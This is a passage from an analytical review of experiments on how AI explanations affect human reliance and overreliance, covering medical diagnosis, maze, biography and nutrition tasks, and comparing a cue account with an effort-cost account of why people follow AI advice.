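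The same problem affects a finding about lay people. Those who counted as deferential had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who know less are more likely to count as deferential under this definition even if they follow the AI no more than others.

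The student comparison also combines all four formats, so it measures deference to the AI's diagnoses and cannot show that knowledge protects people against explanations in particular. Showing that would require evidence that adding reasons to a diagnosis misled students more than physicians. Comparing these two groups is also not enough to establish Columbia DBMI's claim that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

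### Seeing the AI's answer first

The people who saw the AI's output from the start made their final decision after it had disappeared from the screen. Even so, they were more likely to be classified as deferential than people who first judged the photograph alone. The difference averaged about 8 points among lay people. For physicians, it was largest when the AI gave written reasons, at 19 points.

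After adjustment, none of these differences was statistically reliable for any single format. For lay people, all four were between 7 and 10 points in the same direction. Their average is about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the effect is probably real. For physicians, the adjusted average is about 8 points, with a margin of error of 9, and the 19-point difference for written reasons shrinks to 12 (p = .15). Columbia DBMI reports that physicians became "noticeably more likely to defer", but the evidence for that is weak.

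The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy, which differed by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians. It could still affect reliance, because following an AI that is usually right brings gains in accuracy as well as losses. The effect is probably due to anchoring, in which an early answer pulls later judgments towards it. A physician who has already settled on a diagnosis can compare the AI's reasons with it, whereas one who reads the reasons first may look for the features they mention. If so, knowledge protects people only when they use it before the AI answers. Other ways of getting people to commit to an answer first may work too.

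### Students who already had the right answer

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested whether starting with the right answer is enough to protect people. The participants were 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth year. The researchers gave each student 15 cases and asked which of five drugs to prescribe. These 3,855 decisions were treatment choices, though they are often described as diagnoses. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half of them also saw the AI's reasoning. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 62% on a similar test without help, so it made sense to give it some weight.

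The students also had incentives to answer accurately. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug, and accurate answers increased a donation to patients with the nerve disease ALS. If reasons still misled them, it probably wasn't for lack of motivation.

The table shows the average share of points that students put on the right drug after the advice.

| Points on the right drug | AI right, no reasons | AI right, reasons | AI wrong, no reasons | AI wrong, reasons |
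|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All students** | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| **Right at first** | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| **Wrong at first** | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Across all students, reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, so they break even when the AI is right about 44% of the time. Because students chose among five drugs rather than two, a figure below 50% isn't a sign that they could tell right advice from wrong. Many were already wrong before they saw the wrong advice, and those who switched from one wrong drug to another lost no accuracy. As with the physicians, the loss therefore understates how much students followed the AI's mistakes.

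The middle row is the most relevant to whether knowledge protects people. When the AI agreed with students who had favoured the right drug, adding reasons barely raised the share of points they put on it. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered that share by 14 percentage points. Knowing the answer did give these students some protection, since they still put 21% of their points on the right drug after reading reasons for the wrong one, while students who had started out wrong put less than 4% there. But it did not make them less susceptible to the reasons, which removed 40% of the points they would otherwise have kept on the right drug, compared with 27% for students who had started out wrong.

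Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself. Even when the AI gave no reasons, students who had favoured the right drug put only 36% of their points on it after seeing the wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students would have to think the AI was to change their answers as much as they did. When the AI was right, the figure was 88% with reasons and 84% without. When it was wrong, the figure was 79% with reasons and 76% without. Khanna and colleagues emphasise the 15-point gap between 88% and the AI's true accuracy of 73%, but the gap was already about 11 points without reasons.

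An exploratory analysis looked at competence and confidence together. For "humble experts", meaping competent students who were suitably unsure, reasons raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 when the AI was wrong. The reasons would break even only if the AI were right about 78% of the time. This AI was right less often, so they slightly lowered these students' accuracy overall. Less competent students who were confident in wrong answers benefited most. If knowledge protected people, we would expect the reverse, although the competent students also had more right answers to give up. "Expert" here means only that a student did better than their classmates.

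Khanna and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a language model's reasons are equally persuasive whether its answer is right or wrong. They assume this in their mathematical model, and the students' reactions do not prove it. As the Bayes' rule calculation showed, people who treated such reasons as evidence would become too confident. The students did become more sure of their answers after reading reasons for wrong advice.

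Half of the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons reduced the share of points these students put on the right drug by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty made the harm worse. But students who saw probabilities put a larger share on the right drug than the others did, both without reasons (18% against 10%) and with them (12% against 7%). Showing uncertainty seems to have protected students, and adding reasons removed part of that protection.

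*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. The students were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In both experiments, students with some medical knowledge were still misled by bad reasons, but neither experiment included experienced doctors, so we can't tell whether more knowledge would have helped.

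### Doctors who respond to what the reasons say

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays. For some X-rays they got only the AI's findings, and for others they also got a written explanation, a visual one or both. Written explanations led to overreliance on the AI, so medical training was evidently not enough to prevent it. Because the group included students, the study is weaker evidence about experienced doctors.

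Unlike a placebo, these explanations had effects that depended on their content. People did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. They also did worse when the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, because the explanation led them to agree with the wrong answer. Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the answer.

An explanation can accurately describe features of an image and still support a wrong answer. A doctor who checks the description will find it accurate and may trust the answer more, whereas a lay person could not make that check. The knowledge needed to check a description protects people against false ones, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing when the description is true. This may have happened in the skin experiments too. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented visible signs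 but often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present.

Specialists can also benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with an AI's predictions, both with and without explanations. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless lesions weighted equally, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse, and 22 did the same.

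These participants are much closer to the expert in the cue account than physicians who start at 11.5%, so an informative explanation should help them. They did improve slightly, by 2.8 points, but some of that gain could have come from agreeing with the AI more often, as it did for the lay people.

Clinicians can also miss a bad explanation when its fault seems obvious. Michigan Engineering describes an experiment in which biased AI models lowered clinicians' performance. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but seeing this did not help the clinicians recover from the drop in performance. By contrast, the students who looked at pictures of cats and dogs lost trust in a classifier when its boxes marked the background. The clinicians presumably knew that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they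 may not have understood what the explanation revealed about the model, something medical training does not teach.

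## Whether knowledge of AI or a liking for effortful thought protects people

Knowing more about AI might have helped the clinicians see what was wrong with the biased models. People who enjoy thinking hard, or who can hold more in mind at once, might also evaluate explanations better. If so, the cue account predicts a smaller presence effect for all these groups. Few studies test this directly, and most of those measure something other than reliance.

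### AI students and unlabelled numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared 96 computing students on an AI course with 53 online workers who had no background in programming or AI. On a short knowledge test, the students averaged 4.7 out of 5 and the workers 0.9. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in the commentary:

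- One gave reasons in chatty, sometimes joking language.
- One announced each move ("I will move right") without a reason.
- One displayed numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring. All three robots chose the move with the highest Q-value. The numbers therefore show which move a robot will choose, but not why the estimated reward is highest for that move.

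Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, understandability and how much confidence they inspired. Both groups read too much into the numbers, for different reasons. Some workers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it more intelligent. They associated numbers with algorithms and expected the numbers to help them find faults. One student thought the robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked", but admitted not knowing what it would do next. The students had already taken exams on the technique that produces Q-values, but very few worked out what the numbers were.

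Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers", which is slightly harsh on the students, because with labels the numbers would have let them predict every move. Their mistake was to give the robot credit for information they could not yet interpret.

Knowing about AI made the students less impressed by announcements such as "I will move right", since they realised that a line of code could print them. The workers valued the announcements more because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. Some students still took the fluent reasons as evidence of complex thinking, although a separate language program had written them and the robot that gave them made no cleverer choices than the other two robots. The students' knowledge seems to have made them less susceptible to one cue but not to others.

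The closest test of a presence effect here compares the robot that gave reasons with the one that only announced its moves. The students had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons (p < .001), while the workers had no reliable preference (p = .36). This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge of AI protected people from using reasons as cues.

This evidence is weak. There were only about half as many workers as students, so a real preference among the workers would have been harder to detect. The two groups ranked the robot with reasons about equally high, and the students may have ranked the announcing robot lower mainly because they ranked the robot with numbers higher. The reasons also came with jokes, which could have made that robot more appealing however good its reasons were. Participants only watched the robots, so the experiment measured their impressions and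 not how much they would rely on the robots.

### Self-rated knowledge of AI

Most studies ask people how much they know about AI instead of testing them. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck asked 410 human-resources managers in Germany to rate themselves on statements such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level", then divided them into groups with low, medium and high self-rated knowledge.

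All participants first saw a dashboard with an AI's ranking of job applicants and no explanation. They then saw a version with one of three explanations: the features that had mattered for each applicant, what would have changed an applicant's rank, or the general criteria for the ranking. For each dashboard, they marked five statements, such as "The data foundation is known", as "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Guessing would give an average of 1.7 correct answers.

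The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation was added. Bold marks statistically reliable changes.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Important features | What would change the rank | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2.70 → 2.48 | **2.93 → 2.36** | **2.73 → 2.17** |
| **Medium** | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | **2.68 → 2.20** |
| **High** | **1.98 → 3.35** | 2.29 → 2.55 | **2.48 → 2.04** |

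Among managers who used the dashboard without explanations, those who said they knew the most about AI did worst in all three columns. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. The answer format may have revealed it, because "you can't tell" should often be the right answer without explanations, and people who think they understand AI may be more willing to answer yes or no.

The paradox that Kalff and Simbeck describe, in which higher AI literacy goes with lower understanding, holds only for the dashboard without explanations. Managers with high self-rated knowledge scored highest with two of the three kinds of explanation and lowest, by a small margin, with the third.

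Their improvement with the list of important features is the best sign in this study that knowing about AI helps people use an explanation. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because this group scored unusually low without an explanation, while the other two groups with high self-ratings averaged about 2.4. If this group had also started at 2.4, its gain would have been about one correct answer instead of 1.4, which is still larger than any other in the table.

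The declines are harder to interpret because nobody saw a second dashboard without an explanation. People may have done worse with the ranking criteria because they were tired or because the second set of statements was harder. If the criteria did cause the decline, they resembled a placebo in one way. Managers with medium self-ratings rated the dashboard with criteria half a point higher on a five-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, but got about half an answer fewer right on average.

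Kalff and Simbeck also conclude that people need at least moderate AI literacy to see any benefit in explanations, because the ratings rose reliably only in the medium and high groups. But the low group's ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, not much less than the high group's 0.3 to 0.4. With only about 30 people in the low group for each kind of explanation, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

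The larger problem is that a self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence. If people who rate their knowledge of AI highly misread an explanation, either that knowledge does not help or they have less of it than they think. Danry and colleagues found a similar problem when people rated their own knowledge of a headline's topic. Those who rated it higher were more likely to believe a false headline after an AI gave a false reason for it (p = .02). When the AI gave only a wrong verdict, self-ratings made no reliable difference.

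Surveys that rely entirely on self-reports are even weaker evidence. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked people how explainable an AI system seemed, how well they understood it and how they relied on it. Their answers were related as the researchers had predicted, and AI literacy affected the relationships. But people who tend to give high ratings could produce some of these correlations without understanding the system or relying on it any differently.

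### Comfort with technology and anxiety

*The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024) included a placebic group, which most of these studies lack. About 224 Americans saw 60 blurred photographs of familiar objects, each with a label from a simulated AI, and 80% of the labels were right. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy". Another read a placebic explanation, "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy". A third read an informative explanation, which mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Participants rated their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale.

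The researchers measured comfort with technology by asking people whether they found everyday technology easy to use. Less comfortable people agreed more with bare labels than with explained ones. For each extra unit of comfort, the effect of adding a placebic explanation rose by 0.21 points, and the effect of adding an informative one rose by 0.27 points. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if less comfortable people are more likely to treat reasons as cues, since explanations should then raise their agreement most.

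The difference between those two figures, which measures how the content effect varied with comfort, is only 0.06 points per unit. That is small compared with the standard error of about 0.1 on each figure. So comfort with technology changed how people responded to the presence of an explanation, but there is no sign that it changed how they responded to the content.

Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and emotionally unstable, showed a similar pattern. More neurotic people agreed more when there was no explanation, and it made little difference whether the explanation was placebic or informative. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and thorough, did not reliably affect how people responded to either kind of explanation.

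These results count against the simple claim that reasons are most persuasive to people who are uneasy with technology. But they do not contradict the cue account for low-capacity users, because someone who finds computers difficult can judge as well as anyone whether a blurry shape is a trophy. Perhaps the extra text made the system seem more complicated to people who were already uneasy with it, which would be a negative presence effect.

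Pias and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that designers should not give explanations to people with low comfort and high neuroticism. Agreement is only good when the label is right, and the published analysis does not separate right labels from wrong ones, so withholding the explanation might have made these people more accurate or more gullible. Greater agreement with labels shown without explanations also doesn't show that people prefer them. The paper reports how the effect of explanations varied between people but not the average effect, so we can't tell whether the placebic text raised agreement overall.

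### Need for cognition

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, should be more willing to examine an explanation. Cau and Spano tested whether this made them better at judging loan applications in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Their 288 participants had little experience of lending. Some decided alone, others saw an AI's verdict with its confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest saw all of this plus one of four kinds of explanation. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone judged eight more applications, with a small bonus for each right answer.

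Among people who saw explanations, those who scored above the median were not reliably more accurate than low scorers and did not reliably find the task easier. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy runs from about four points worse to six points better for high scorers, so a large advantage is unlikely.

However, equal accuracy does not imply equal reliance, because the AI was right in only five of the eight cases. By the earlier formula for accuracy, if high scorers had followed the AI ten percentage points less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2.5 points, which is too little for the study to have detected. The paper concludes that reliance did not differ with need for cognition, but its results include no test of this.

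People who like effortful thought also had little to gain from it. As a group, those who saw the AI's advice followed it in about 69% of the cases where it was right and 77% of those where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was 52%, close to guessing (calculated from the published rates for each case). They evidently could not tell good advice from bad, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's view that motivation helps little without ability.

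Both low and high scorers ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the AI's verdict third. The researchers had expected low scorers to pay more attention to the verdict than to the explanation. These rankings do not show that either group evaluated the explanations, because people might also call an explanation important if it had merely reassured them.

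Earlier studies reviewed by Cau and Spano had mixed results. In a 2019 experiment by Millecamp and colleagues, people used a music recommender to make a playlist. Explanations made people who scored low on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, more confident in their playlists and made high scorers less confident. We would expect roughly this pattern if low scorers found the explanations reassuring and high scorers examined them, although the experiment measured confidence in a matter of taste. In a 2020 follow-up, the same team found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived explanations.

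In the first music experiment, explanations appeared only when people asked for them, while in the second they were always visible. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter mainly when the design makes people do something. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) fits this pattern, because designs that forced people to engage with the AI's explanations helped those with a high need for cognition more. A nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina is a partial exception. When people received explanations without recommendations, those with a high need for cognition learned more, even though nothing forced them to engage. But people who get an explanation without a recommendation have to work out the answer themselves, which may have the same effect as forcing them to engage.

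There may also be no pattern to explain. Researchers often test need for cognition as one of several comparisons in a larger experiment, so some positive results will arise by chance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested it more directly, predicting in advance that need for cognition would change how much explanations affected overreliance in the hardest mazes. Cau and Spano report that the study found no evidence of this, and suggest that the mazes may have been so hard that nearly everyone relied on the AI.

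### Working memory and cognitive reflection

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. People checking an explanation need it to consider the AI's answer, the reasons and the facts of the case together, so those with less working memory may need cues more.

In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested how well 215 adults remembered which boxes on a grid held which numbers. The participants also read short stories about AI systems that detected skin cancer, set car insurance prices and chose social media posts, and rated how important it was to understand each system's decisions, from 0 to 10. The average was 7.3 for skin cancer, 7.6 for insurance and 6.2 for social media.

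The correlations between working memory and wanting explanations were all close to zero, from −.07 to .01, although the researchers had expected people with better working memory to want explanations more. A study of this size would probably have detected a correlation of .2, so any relationship is likely to be weak, at least in this sample. However, the researchers excluded people with outlying memory scores. Since the average was 45 out of a possible 60, most of those people probably had low scores, and working memory should matter most for them.

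Wanting an explanation also differs from being persuaded by one, since a person who asks for reasons might check them or might feel reassured just by getting them. Nobody in this study used an AI, so it provides no evidence about the presence effect. It does give another reason to be careful with self-ratings, because people's ratings of their own intellect correlated at only .22 with their memory scores.

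Research on older kinds of automation comes closer to measuring reliance. Liebherr and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people with lower working memory trusted automation more, perhaps because they needed its help more. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* mentions earlier work in which people with better working memory used an automated aid more effectively in a simulated air-defence task. The genetic study linked a gene that affects brain chemistry to better decisions with an unreliable aid, but it had no memory scores for its 100 participants, so it could not test whether memory explained the link. These results cannot show how memory changes the effect of adding an explanation.

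No study seems to have measured both working memory and reliance on AI answers with and without explanations. The closest is an experiment by Danry and colleagues that measured how far an AI's wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs. Participants also answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people can resist a quick answer that may be wrong.

For news headlines, people with higher scores were not reliably harder to mislead, whether the AI gave only a wrong verdict (p = .20) or also gave a false reason (p = .15). If anything, the false reasons misled high scorers slightly more about false headlines and slightly less about true ones, which none of the accounts predicts.

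The test is crude because it has only three questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also mixes ability with willingness, because people can fail it by not bothering to think twice. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may have deferred to the AI instead of reflecting, or that new claims in the explanations may have overwhelmed them. A simpler possibility is that people couldn't check factual claims by reflection alone, such as the claim in one of the false reasons that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook.

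## The cost of checking an explanation

A web search would show whether Elon Musk offered to buy Facebook, but it would take a minute or two, and someone who misjudges a headline in an online experiment loses almost nothing. According to the cost account, people skip such checks because they aren't worth the effort.

### When a check is worth the effort

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, often an unconscious one, rather than an inevitable result of how people think.

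A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right and *B* the value of a right answer to the person. Let *s* be the share of the AI's mistakes that a check would reveal, assuming the person can then correct them, and let *k* be the cost of checking. Someone who simply follows the AI gains *p* · *B* on average. Someone who checks also gains (1 − *p*) · *s* · *B* from the mistakes they catch, but pays *k*. Checking is worthwhile if

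(1 − *p*) · *s* · *B* > *k*.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents. These numbers and the ones below are invented. The price of effort is what someone would want to be paid for it.

| Task | Mistakes a check would reveal | Gain from checking | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small maze** | 100% | 10 cents | 2 cents | Yes |
| **Large maze** | 90% | 9 cents | 20 cents | No |
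| **Large maze with the AI's route drawn in** | 90% | 9 cents | 4 cents | Yes |
| **Mole with written reasons** | 5% | 0.5 cents | 4 cents | No |

The first three rows could describe the same person, who has high capacity on the small maze and low capacity on the large one until they see the AI's route. In the last row, about the mole, the problem is a lack of knowledge. If a right answer were worth $5, the large maze would be worth checking even without the route. Checking the reasons about the mole would be barely worthwhile, and the person would still miss 95% of the AI's mistakes.

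Overreliance can also be sensible. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking the small maze perfectly would gain a person half a cent but cost them two cents. People may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it improves.

Whether people check an explanation depends on how often they *think* the AI is right. If fluent reasons raise that estimate from 80% to 90%, checking seems half as useful, so a cue can work by making a check seem unnecessary. The cue and cost accounts overlap here, but they differ on explanations that people don't check. Under the cost account, an unchecked explanation should leave reliance the same as no explanation would, whereas under the cue account it should raise reliance.

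### Highlighted routes and written directions

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people to test whether the effort of checking an AI's explanation affects whether people check it. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it far enough could see the mistake.

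The first study tested suggestions with and without highlights on 340 people. Among people who saw no highlights, overreliance was much higher on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). The table shows how much higher the odds of following a wrong suggestion were without highlights than with them. Its figures are converted from published estimates that appear to be log-odds.

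| Maze | Odds of overreliance without highlights, relative to with them | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** (10 by 10) | 1.2 times | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| **Medium** (25 by 25) | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| **Large** (50 by 50) | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 16 |

Highlights clearly reduced overreliance on large mazes, where they saved people the most work. The researchers had predicted a benefit on medium mazes too, but did not find a reliable one. They count their prediction of no difference on small mazes as confirmed, but the interval is so wide that highlights could have helped there as much as on large mazes. The study establishes that an explanation can reduce overreliance when a task is laborious, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty.

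In the second study, another 170 people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow square by square. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the route highlighted, on both medium and large mazes. Both formats gave the same route, so the difference fits well with the idea that people rely more on wrong suggestions when explanations take more effort to check. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a format. They recruited this group after the first study and compared it with the earlier groups.

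Written directions made no detectable difference to overreliance compared with the bare suggestion, whatever the size of the maze. This result best separates the two accounts, because if any explanation works as a cue, people who didn't bother to follow the directions should have relied on the AI more than people who had no directions. On large mazes, the estimated effect of written directions was a slight reduction in overreliance, less than a tenth as large as the reduction from highlights (calculated from the published log-odds).

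But this test doesn't rule out the cue account. The comparison was unplanned, and its likely margin of error is wide enough that the presence of an explanation could still have doubled the odds of overreliance. A list of turns also sounds much less like a reason than a fluent paragraph does. The researchers had deliberately removed features that might raise trust, for instance by always calling the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", and participants had seen it make mistakes during practice. The result shows only that an unchecked explanation doesn't always raise reliance.

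### Obvious mistakes and higher pay

To see how far overreliance could fall, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes more obvious on large mazes. For 16 people, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, the route turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be somewhat above zero, but people evidently don't follow an AI they know is wrong.

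This remedy is hard to apply elsewhere. To turn the route blue, the system has to detect that the route goes through a wall, and a system that can detect its own mistake could withhold the answer instead. A mole has no equivalent of a wall that a computer could check for.

The fourth study varied the benefit by offering each of 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per right answer on some large mazes and 50 cents on others. The larger bonus cut the odds of overreliance by about 60%, and highlights cut them by more than 90%. People who were following the AI to save effort should respond to money like this. But under both models of persuasion, so should people who can evaluate the content, and anyone can trace a path through a maze, so the result doesn't distinguish the cost account from the cue account.

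The last study measured how much money people would give up to make an AI's suggestion easier to check. Each of 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, worth 10 cents, and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice, and the researchers took the final offer to be the point at which the two options were equally attractive. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits per maze, or roughly 2 cents, for highlights than for written directions, which were harder to check. They also gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones.

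These choices support the idea that people value explanations for the work they save. They do not show that people weigh effort against benefit each time they rely on an AI, because choosing between two advertised options is more deliberate than glancing at a suggestion and accepting it.

### Laborious decisions and ambiguous ones

A route through a maze is an unusual explanation because following it shows whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights in most AI systems, which mark influential words or parts of an image, give much less complete information.

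Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested highlights of that kind in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and found nearly the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against its suggestion. Everyone saw 14 right suggestions and five wrong ones, and the wrong ones came from a pool of 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified.

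The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people's answers split evenly among the five professions. More than 80% of people agreed in the easy group, and fewer than 60% did in the hard group.

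On easy biographies, people with highlights followed wrong suggestions less often than people without them. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights followed wrong suggestions slightly more often. The overall trend is statistically significant (p = .039), but the reversal on the hardest biographies is not. The trend is also based on 14 biographies, most of them of medium difficulty. The published analysis accounts for differences between participants but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty, so a few unusual texts could have produced much of the pattern.

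Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to have no effect on easy decisions, which people could make alone, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They now suggest that people can use highlights to catch a mistake only if they already have a good idea of the right answer. If the AI suggests "teacher" for someone who is obviously a surgeon, the reader can see from the highlighted words how it went wrong. But highlighting "patients" doesn't help a reader who is unsure whether the person is a physician or a surgeon.

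The maze and biography results are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze has one clear solution that anyone can confirm, but it takes longer to solve. This raises *k* in the inequality, and highlighting the route lowers it again. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it has more than one plausible answer, which lowers *s*, and highlighting words doesn't raise it. The mole is more like the hard biography, so the success of highlights on large mazes is little reason to expect them to help with the mole.

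On the hardest biographies, the cost account predicts that explanations will make no difference, since nobody can use them, while the cue account predicts that they will increase overreliance. Zhang and colleagues found a slight increase, but it is too uncertain to favour either account.

### Measuring difficulty from brain activity

Difficulty also varies between people. In another experiment, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of 34 people while they identified objects in noisy pictures (*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*). The researchers used the ratio between two kinds of brain wave, which changes as a task becomes more demanding, to class each picture as low or high workload for each person. These classes matched the researchers' own labels of "easy" and "hard" 79% of the time. Some of the mismatches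 were probably measurement error, but people also differ in which pictures they find hard.

Participants first chose one of four labels for each picture on their own, then saw the AI's label and chose again. For half of the pictures, they also saw a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, the odds that people would keep their own right answer rather than switch to the AI's wrong one were about ten times lower under high workload. Heatmaps had no detectable effect on overreliance at either workload level.

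Part of the tenfold drop comes from how the researchers counted. They counted people who switched from one wrong label to the AI's wrong label as overrelying, but left out people who kept their own wrong label. Even if people switched equally often on every picture, the odds would fall by the same proportion as the share of first answers that were right. That would explain the whole drop only if first answers were right a tenth as often under high workload, which is unlikely.

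Under high workload, people seem to have become worse at judging when to switch, as we would expect if *s* had fallen. If they had simply trusted the AI more when struggling, they should have adopted both right and wrong advice more often, but they were no more likely to adopt right advice. However, each choice had a six-second limit, which left little time for checking, and the heatmaps often marked a sensible part of the picture even when the label was wrong.

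### Making people think first

If people skip checks to save effort, designers can make skipping less attractive. One way is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think about it, as a compulsory hospital checklist does. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of this on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

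Some people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In one variant, the AI also reported its confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same explanation, but people had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how well people picked the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

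| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right choice, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right choice when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% with forcing. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions widened from about 8 points to about 19, so forcing made people more selective. They still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

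Buçinca and her co-authors intended the forcing designs to make people engage with the AI's explanations. But every forcing design came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show that this engagement caused the improvement. People may have looked at the plate and formed their own opinion while waiting for the AI, and an AI that gave no reasons might have produced the same improvement.

Both accounts can explain the result. With a compulsory 30-second wait, people give up less time by stopping to think, because they have to wait anyway. The wait also gives them more time to evaluate the content, which should make them rely less on cues. Most people know that bread has more carbohydrates than lettuce, so the benefit may not carry over to tasks that need specialist knowledge.

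### Who benefited from forcing, and who liked it

*To Trust or to Think* reports that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% in this group and from 9% to 26% among the others, so the gains differed by only about 4 percentage points.

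The claim depends on a stricter score that also required the best replacement. On that score, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. Only the high scorers' improvement was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two improvements is only about 1.4 standard errors (calculated from the published statistics), so it could easily be due to chance.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations, but did not find the task any more difficult. On average, they also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it often, though neither difference was reliable. The researchers describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this largely on correlations, since people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Enjoyable designs may make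 people careless, but it could equally be that people who trust an AI follow it more, whatever the design.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

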